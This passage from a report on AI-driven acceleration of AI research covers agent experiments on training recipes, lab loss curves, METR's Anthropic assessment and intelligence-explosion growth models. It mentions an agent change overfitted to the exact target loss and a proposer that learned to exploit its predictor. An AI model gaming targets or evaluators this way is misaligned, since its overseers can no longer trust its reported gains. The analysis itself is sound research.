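| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shown 300 past results | 4.0 | 41% |
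| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 past results | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 39% |

After training, the small model's average gain was more than twice that of GPT-6 Sol, although GPT-6 Sol with past results made fewer harmful proposals. When Lin and colleagues left one family of models out of training, the small model still achieved an average gain of 53.7 on that family, compared with 21.6 for the best alternative.

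If the untrained Qwen model is treated as choosing by chance, training raised β in Luuk's model, the probability that judgement picks out a helpful change, from zero to about 0.44. The number of tests per harmless proposal fell from 3.4 to 1.6. These rates are much higher than the 3% in Karpathy's loop, mainly because each proposal only had to beat a fixed reference recipe, while Karpathy's agent had to beat a recipe it had already improved many times.

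The predictions needed regular correction. Lin and colleagues paused the training three times to run some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest, and added the real results to its records. Without this step, the proposer learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated, and the predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing. With corrections, it stayed above 60%. A predictor can therefore learn to judge training recipes from a few hundred experiments, but it quickly becomes unreliable when the search moves away from the designs those experiments covered.

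### How gains grow with spending

More computation helps only if the agents keep finding improvements. In July 2026, METR gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. The agents worked for up to five days, and most of the cost came from training runs.

METR re-ran the agents' solutions many times to remove lucky results. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no speedup. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same gain.

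To compare this with human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. A 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same gain. The agent gives better value than people only below that budget. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. With the full $10,000, people would be expected to achieve a 4% speedup, well above either agent's.

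The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human effort. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if a 1% speedup costs $1,000 of human time and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The estimate also leaves out the time that other researchers spent on the papers behind some of the records.

METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find these quickly and then run short, so running the same agent twice does not double the gain. Fable 5's longer run also slowed down, removing 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next seven and a half days. But it kept making progress, and METR's test did not include Fable 5 or any later model, so an expenditure horizon measured now could be much higher.

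The figures for human work are more direct evidence about the design space. The effort needed for a 1% speedup stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. That effort should have risen if good changes had been running out. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and both interviewed contributors felt that ideas were getting harder to find, though their growing experience made up for it. Earlier progress had taken much less effort, at about $200 per 1%, because contributors were mostly importing ideas that others had already developed. One of the two interviewed contributors tried about 30 ideas over three days and found one that worked, a success rate close to that of Karpathy's agent.

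### How far the agents get from human designs

All these searches begin with good code. The training file in autoresearch already contains Muon and several other recent improvements, and METR's agents started from a recipe that people had refined 77 times. Steady progress from such a starting point shows that agents can still find improvements close to current designs, but not that they could have reached these designs from an LSTM or could find better ones that are very different.

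Most of the agents' changes are also small. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in METR's test were good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. He rejected some as too closely fitted to the exact target, such as GPT-5.5's change that stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the goal. His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which METR describes as the kind of optimization that people often contribute.

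Some improvements that agents appear to discover may be ones they memorized in training. When METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had found after that date. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to those in three later records without giving a source. METR discarded those runs and started from the March 2026 record instead, after checking that none of the models seemed to have memorized any later improvements.

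Prime Intellect's offline runs reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a model without internet access can't look up new records but can still remember papers and code from its training. The successful ingredients all resembled published methods, so Fable 5 may have closed much of the gap by recalling the right ideas and testing them well. That is still useful to a company trying to improve its models, but weaker evidence that agents can keep making progress once the published ideas run out.

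The largest remaining uncertainty is whether the agents' improvements hold in larger models. The speedrun model has 124 million weights, and Wijaya's models had fewer than 10 million. Lin and colleagues' experiments included models of 486 million weights trained on 8 billion tokens, and their proposer worked on a new model family, but they didn't test whether its proposals still helped at much larger sizes. Karpathy's improvements transferred from 12 to 24 layers, which is encouraging, but the Evolved Transformer also looked good until researchers trained larger versions. None of these loops routinely tested promising designs at several sizes.

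## What the leading laboratories' own measurements show

The agents described above worked on models that train in minutes. Only a few companies can observe whether improvements continue in the largest models, and they rarely publish their findings. If good designs were running out, or if most gains from small experiments disappeared in larger models, the loss of successive frontier models should level off. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released their loss records, and METR spent several weeks studying Anthropic's internal data.

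### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a chart of the pretraining loss of 13 models, all measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. The chart starts with GPT-3.5 in 2022 and ends with GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. All 13 are base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Since loss is a logarithm, this means that the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. By this fit, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, more than in the three to four years before it. The fit leaves out the internal model, whose loss is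 lower still.

The factor of seven is less certain than the break. METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except with GPT-4.5, a larger model. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

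### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

In the scaling formula from the previous sections, L = E + A·C^(−α), each doubling of the training computation C cuts the loss above the floor E by the same fraction, so the absolute gains shrink. Suppose the loss is 1.0 above the floor, α is 0.05 and computation quadruples every year. The loss then falls by 0.067 in the first year, 0.062 in the second and 0.058 in the third. Better algorithms act like extra computation in this formula, so steady improvement in algorithms leads to the same gradual slowdown. The loss falls faster only if computation and efficiency together grow faster than before.

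The growth required depends heavily on the earlier rate. In the formula, loss falls at a speed proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective computation, which is computation multiplied by efficiency gains. If effective computation had been growing threefold a year, a sevenfold acceleration would require growth of about 2,200-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing only 1.3-fold a year because pretraining had stalled, growth of about sixfold a year would be enough. The break looks far less extraordinary if something had been slowing progress in OpenAI's base models.

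### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own record on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study. The loss curve runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

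OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses both keep falling. METR added a comparison to its earlier analysis, which Techkoll summarizes. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling.

A discovery that spread through the whole industry, or a general jump in what AI can contribute to research, should have bent OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves at about the same time. The bend was sharp at OpenAI and mild at Anthropic, which suggests that much of OpenAI's break had causes specific to the company.

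### What could have bent OpenAI's curve

The simplest possible explanation for the 2026 fall in OpenAI's losses is more training computation. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see them plotted against training computation. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell whether the newer models' lower losses come from better designs or just from bigger training runs. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, has a similar loss to GPT-5.5, which is some sign that size matters. The first part of the 2026 fall therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached.

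*gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment by the pseudonymous gw, gives a more specific account. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the improvements it had accumulated in the meantime, and then did increasingly large training runs on computing capacity it had not been able to use well. The timing is plausible, since five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra and outside estimates suggest that a very large training run takes three to four months. The commenter calls this explanation the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

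If that is right, the average over the whole record, between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the underlying pace than either line. That average is about twice the earlier rate and less than a third of the recent one. The account would also suggest that improvements combine at the largest scale, which small experiments can't establish, because two years of separately developed changes would have gone into one model and still produced a large gain together. But the account rests on public remarks and guesses about dates, and OpenAI has not said which changes went in.

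AI-assisted discovery is the most consequential explanation, but the loss record contains little evidence for it. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz wrote that gains in compute efficiency, rather than more computation, appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki, a chief scientist, expects a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. His forecast suggests he probably didn't think AI had already caused such a burst in 2026.

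Better data could lower the loss without any change to the network or the optimizer. Raschka cites choosing how much code to include in the training mix as an example of the dull work that still brings gains. Since OpenAI measures its loss on code, training on more code, or on code more like the test code, would lower the curve directly, even if the model got no better at anything else. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than model recipes in small models. They add that better model designs may have helped mainly by preventing instability and other breakdowns, which made larger training runs possible. This would fit a company that had trouble scaling up and then solved it.

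Finally, part of the curve's shape could come from how loss was measured. OpenAI changed its token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not be corrected for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens in the old vocabulary and a model's average loss per token is 0.50. If the new vocabulary covers the same file with 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of 0.56. An uncorrected switch could have hidden progress at GPT-4o and made the early line too flat. It couldn't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the vocabulary again. OpenAI also says that its sample of unseen code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

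The public facts best fit a mixture of fixes to pretraining and larger training runs. Either would explain why the earlier line was so flat and why Anthropic's curve bends less. AI-assisted research could also have contributed, perhaps by speeding up the fixes.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

If the loss measures something important about intelligence, a sharp change in the loss should show up in what models can do. METR looked for such a change in two broad scores, its own METR Capability Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Neither shows a break in early 2026.

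In a December 5 research note, which Techkoll describes, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offer a possible reason. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. How much each factor contributes has varied over time among OpenAI's models, and both indexes let a model use output tokens flexibly. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports.

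OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica, who credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan says large-scale reinforcement learning also gave Anthropic's models big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss.

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also fits the hypothesis. It found that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared on three of its four measures. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It used programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

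On this reading, OpenAI kept improving its models from 2023 to 2025 by searching a different part of the design space. When pretraining stalled, most of the gains came from reasoning and reinforcement learning. When pretraining recovered, the overall score kept rising at about the same pace, which would mean that gains from reasoning and reinforcement learning had slowed or that the score depends only weakly on loss. A stall in one component is therefore poor evidence that AI design as a whole is running out of improvements.

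The straight capability trend could also be partly an artefact. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggests that such indexes may tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and developers train models in response to benchmarks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Loss covers only the first stage of training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a broader study by METR of how fast Anthropic's models were improving overall. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing staffing, training computation and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

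The public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the size of the acceleration depends on METR's analysis of the scores. The last row of the table gives dprkay's alternative fit to the same graph.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
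| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4x |
| dprkay, a one-time jump followed by a new slope | 1.63x |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

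The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters for searchability because a jump could come from one unusually large model or one good idea, while a lasting change of slope requires improvements to arrive faster. The scores of public models alone are consistent with Anthropic's Mythos model being a single jump and nothing else changing. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay's fit, which includes both a jump and a steeper slope, also matches the points well, though the points have wide error bars.

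METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says the estimate is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI contributed in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in late 2026, proposes instead that Anthropic's acceleration may just be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI showed earlier. Each company sped up once. The slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and the slope of Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's acceleration is another case of one large find spreading to a second developer.

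Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. As dprkay notes, one quoted researcher's favoured explanation appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

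The redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This finding bears most directly on whether good designs are running out, but readers cannot check the analysis behind it.

### How much comes from running more experiments

Training computation goes into the final models. Research computation goes into the experiments that decide what those models should be, and METR's statement about training computation doesn't cover it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this omission changes the answer. He uses a model in which

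software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45.

If AI doubles what researchers can do and the computation for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. But a company whose researchers produce twice as many testable ideas has a strong reason to double its research computation too. If it does, progress doubles, and on a logarithmic scale labour supplies 55% of that gain and computation 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research computation, leaving 20% unexplained.

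The split assumes that the company can expand its research computation at a steady price. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the argument, reports that Tadepalli concedes this is probably false, since the chips have to come from new purchases or from other uses. If computation gets more expensive as the company expands it, the company adds less and AI deserves more of the credit. By Tadepalli's figures, AI's share would reach 80% only if the price rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of computation. METR may also have counted the extra experiments as an effect of AI, because they became worthwhile only once AI could write the code for them. The disagreement would then be mostly about accounting, though the two versions imply different effects from a limit on research computation.

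One Anthropic researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. If 3% of ideas succeed, as in Karpathy's autoresearch run, ten tests have a 26% chance of finding at least one improvement. Researchers can therefore make faster progress by testing more ideas, even if the ideas are no better than before, as long as enough of them still succeed.

### Progress per attempt

The records don't show whether that success rate is holding steady. Each of the 13 losses comes from a finished model that combines many choices about architecture, optimizer, data and size. No ablations accompany the losses, so nobody can tell which changes lowered them. The companies also haven't published how many ideas they tried and rejected.

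The missing count of experiments matters because the effort has grown quickly. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year. dprkay also reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the heaviest AI users among the company's researchers doubled their use of AI in about five weeks, to some $7,500 a day. When a company's gains double, the gain per experiment stays the same if it ran twice as many experiments and falls to a fifth if it ran ten times as many, but the loss curve would be the same in both cases.

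Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how large the increase in effort might be in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Because training computation also drives progress, doubling the overall pace through better methods alone requires efficiency gains to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment computation matter equally, and computation doesn't speed up, research labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic employees informally report a similar speed-up of about 12x, but Cotra assumed her allowance for harder ideas rather than measuring it. The frontier is still advancing, but each further improvement may be taking considerably more work to find.

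## What searchability implies for accelerating AI progress

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that AI progress may not speed up even if people and AI agents keep finding improvements. AI could do all the research and progress could still slow down if each new idea took more work than the last. This contrasts with the view of the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

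Even if AI agents can always find another improvement, their progress speeds up only if their productivity grows faster than the work each improvement takes. Suppose agents do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and each improvement makes them 5% more productive. If each improvement takes 3% more work than the one before, it takes about 98% as long to find (1.03/1.05), and after 50 improvements the next one takes about 38% of the original time. If each improvement takes 10% more work, the time grows by about 5% with each one, and after 50 improvements it is about ten times as long.

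Whether each AI improvement speeds up the next depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the work each improvement takes. Evidence that the next improvement is achievable doesn't show that it does, and worst-case intractability results don't measure how fast either one grows.

### Early arguments about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to reframe the dispute as one about such rates. He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. People were already citing human evolution, the growth of computing power and the history of chess programs as evidence on this question. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed return-on-investment curve and say which versions the historical evidence had already ruled out.

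The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one AI project could suddenly pull ahead. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange quoted in Yudkowsky (1998), he argued that if a half dozen big insights explained most AI progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this is far from true, he inferred that progress needs many little insights that take years to learn. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later passage describing the scenario Hanson doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in software architecture and its AI quickly improves. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version seems to assume that the tools available to everyone else barely improve in the meantime.

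The evidence is mixed on Hanson's premise that progress comes from many small insights. The speedrun's 31x gain came from 76 mostly small steps, but Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 to two large changes. If Hanson is right, it is harder for one team to leap ahead of the world, but progress can still accelerate. The agents in the example above accelerated with gains of only 5%.

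François Chollet, creator of the neural network library Keras, argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that, of the billions of human brains that have existed, none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* summarizes his further views that human intelligence resides largely in civilization and that the environment, not the brain, is currently the bottleneck.

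The first of these arguments has little force against today's AI companies, which combine thousands of researchers, many copies of their models and a large published literature rather than relying on a lone mind. The argument about the environment is stronger, because an AI researcher has to learn from experiments, and more intelligence may not make those experiments much cheaper.

### The ratio that decides

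Economists now often reduce Yudkowsky's curve to one number:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs).

Efficiency here means how much AI work a given amount of hardware can do, and the main research input is labour. If the number of researchers and efficiency both double every year, r is 1. If efficiency quadruples each year while the number of researchers doubles, r is 2. (Luuk's model used r for something else, the fraction of changes that help.)

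Companies now get more researchers by hiring. If AI fully automates the research and hardware stays fixed, more researchers can come only from efficiency, since doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The threshold for r is 1 because above that value the larger workforce more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next doubling, so the doubling takes less time, while below it the doubling takes more.

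Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard growth model to calculate how quickly this could happen. With slightly different symbols, it is

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^d,

where A is efficiency and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how strongly the pace responds to effort, and d measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. In this model, r = λ/d. After full automation, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−d) and rises only if λ is greater than d.

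Chan and colleagues average published estimates to get λ = 1.40 and d = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the previous one. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The table compares this case with one where r is 0.7 (λ = 0.7 and d = 1) and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

| Doubling | Months it takes, r = 1.39 | Total months, r = 1.39 | Months it takes, r = 0.7 | Total months, r = 0.7 |
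|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 64.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 23.8 | 107.0 |

In the first case, progress is more than ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so what would now take a year takes about five weeks. In the second case, progress slows, but efficiency still rises 512-fold in nine years. A design space can therefore be searchable enough to transform AI without supporting explosive progress.

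The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Halving both λ and d leaves r unchanged, but a tenfold acceleration then takes about 32 months instead of 17. A λ of 1.40 is also unusually high, because it means that doubling research effort more than doubles the pace of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

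The model also leaves out the time needed to train each new generation of AI. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that runaway growth requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero, however large the improvements become. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, but the third doubling in the fast case above already takes less than that. Developers would have to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or make training runs much shorter. Physical limits must also eventually bring r below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, estimates a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

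### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, is the best-known evidence that improvements get harder to find. They found that keeping up the same rate of progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took substantially more research over time. AI developers have also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, each of which developers can do only once.

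In the formula above, such findings mean that d is greater than zero, but they don't show that r is below 1. Unlike a better variety of wheat, a better AI model can do research itself, so AI doesn't have to get all its extra researchers from elsewhere, as agriculture does. That may or may not be enough to offset the growing difficulty.

The speedrun shows how much the answer can depend on the period studied. METR estimates that the human effort per 1% speedup rose more than tenfold after the early records and then levelled off.

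Tadepalli collects estimates of r from several fields, including computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) and AI software (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). The estimates' ranges come from different statistical methods, so their widths are only roughly comparable.

| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
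| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, mainly running | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The inputs are also crude. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting people who have published papers in a field, which can miss useful work in neighbouring fields. They say the debate rests on shakier data than most people realize. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence from Erdil and colleagues as inconclusive, but treats an explosion as plausible enough to prepare for. The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical, and argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the growth assumptions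 behind such forecasts lack support.

Tadepalli's own estimate puts less weight on training than the others do. He relies mainly on how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen, because the efficiency of running a model determines how many AI researchers a set of chips can support. He estimates that efficiency grew 2.51-fold a year while research staff grew 2.36-fold, which gives

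r = log 2.51 / log 2.36 ≈ 1.07.

Tadepalli adds a second condition for an explosion, which is that the share of research tasks only humans can do must shrink fast enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. His central estimate for the corresponding ratio is 3.45, well above the required 1. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. The figure depends heavily on efficiency growth: it was 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

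Anson Ho's guess about training efficiency leaves much room for disagreement about r. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r of about 2.7 for a tenfold yearly gain and 0.8 for a twofold gain, the low end of Ho's range.

These estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models today's partly automated research and finds that progress sustains its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index increases research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from reported gains in engineers' productivity puts the increase at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, below the threshold, though the figure has been rising. An acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic can therefore occur without being self-sustaining.

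### Gains that need larger training runs

Past estimates of efficiency growth come from years in which training runs grew enormously. Some improvements help more at larger scales, so part of their measured gain came from that growth. An r calculated from these estimates would therefore be too high for fixed hardware.

The difference could change the answer. Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate an efficiency gain of 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 when training computation grows as it did historically, but only 155x when it stays at 10¹⁸ operations. Spreading each gain over eight years and dividing by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r of about 1.45 for the first and about 0.73 for the second. This is only a rough illustration, because the staff figure covers a shorter and more recent period. The second result also depends on the fixed amount of computation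 chosen, and 10¹⁸ operations is tiny by current standards.

Scale may also determine which improvements researchers can find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small experiments by a team at the University of Chicago. The team concluded that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so researchers couldn't have found them in small models and then scaled them up.

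In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (November 2026) replies to the argument about inflated gains. He accepts that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely but expects the effect to be small. In his hypothetical example, mixtures of experts give a 1.1x gain at 10²⁰ operations and a 4x gain at 10²⁵. If developers adopt the method while training runs are small and then use a thousand times as much computation, counting the full 4x as algorithmic progress greatly overstates what they would have gained on fixed hardware.

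Davidson guesses that companies don't measure progress this way. In his second invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It estimates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the measured gain is about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the corrected gain is 2.5x.

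The correction is small because the 2025 scaling curve already includes the growing benefits of older methods. Only one year's growth in computation inflates the result, and comparing models every few months would reduce the bias further.

But even a modest correction matters when r is close to 1. Going from 3.3x to 2.5x lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. The same correction would reduce an r of 1.89 to about 1.44, still well above the threshold, but would reduce an r of 1.26 to 0.96, just below it. Davidson's calculation also takes the 2026 algorithms as given, so it doesn't show whether researchers would have found them without larger training runs. In another post, *Updates from METR report* (2026), he acknowledges that progress might be much slower if it depends on algorithms that only emerge at new scales.

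Forethought notes that scale dependence could instead make an explosion more likely. If larger computers open up new sets of possible improvements, an explosion that starts after another large hardware expansion might yield many more improvements than past experience suggests.

Companies could largely settle the measurement question by training models with their newest algorithms at last year's scale and publishing how the results compare with last year's scaling curve. To show whether new discoveries need larger runs, they would also have to report the smallest experiment in which each major improvement was visible. Estimating r also requires knowing how fast research inputs are growing, including how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

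### What it costs to test ideas

Even in an easily searched design space, most ideas fail. If 3% succeed, as in Karpathy's autoresearch run, each improvement takes about 33 trials on average. If every trial uses 1% of the computation of a frontier training run, finding one improvement takes about a third of the computation of a full run. If trials must be ten times as large to be convincing, finding one improvement takes more than three full runs' worth. Millions of AI researchers could produce plenty of ideas, but their shared supply of chips would limit how many they could test.

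Efficiency gains help if experiments can stay the same size, since researchers can then run more of them on the same hardware. They help much less if each experiment has to use a fixed share of a frontier run's computation, because better algorithms then make both the experiment and the final model more capable without letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier runs, but nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they do.

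Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula to show how computation could limit the speed of research. With equal weights on labour L and experimental computation K, both measured relative to today, the formula is

pace = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

A more negative ρ means labour is a poorer substitute for computation. If labour becomes unlimited while K stays at 1, the first term vanishes and the pace can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). When ρ is −0.2, this limit is 32 times today's pace, close to the figure of about 30 that Forethought reports, and would still allow a year's progress in less than two weeks. When ρ is −1, the limit is only twice today's pace, which would rule out anything like an explosion.

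Davidson treats Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration as evidence against the most extreme bottlenecks, because METR thinks AI caused most of it and growth in training computation didn't speed up. But he finds a limit at several times today's pace more plausible than such bottlenecks, and the acceleration is little evidence for or against such a limit. His inference also assumes that growth in the computation used for experiments didn't speed up, though he mentions that it may have. If it did, the acceleration doesn't show how much labour alone can speed up progress.

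### Can better judgement replace experiments?

Good judgement could make up for limited computation by rejecting bad ideas before anyone tests them. Lin and colleagues' trained proposer is some of the best evidence for this. By the rough estimate given earlier, it picked out a helpful change about 44% of the time, after correcting for chance. In a search where only 3% of ideas help, the same judgement would cut the average number of trials needed to find a helpful one from 33 to about two. The real saving would probably be smaller, because Lin and colleagues tested the proposer on a much easier task than improving a highly tuned recipe.

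Chan and colleagues also cite a study in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to do this better. Prime Intellect's strongest agents used a simpler method to save computation. They repeated runs a few times to decide which results to test fully.

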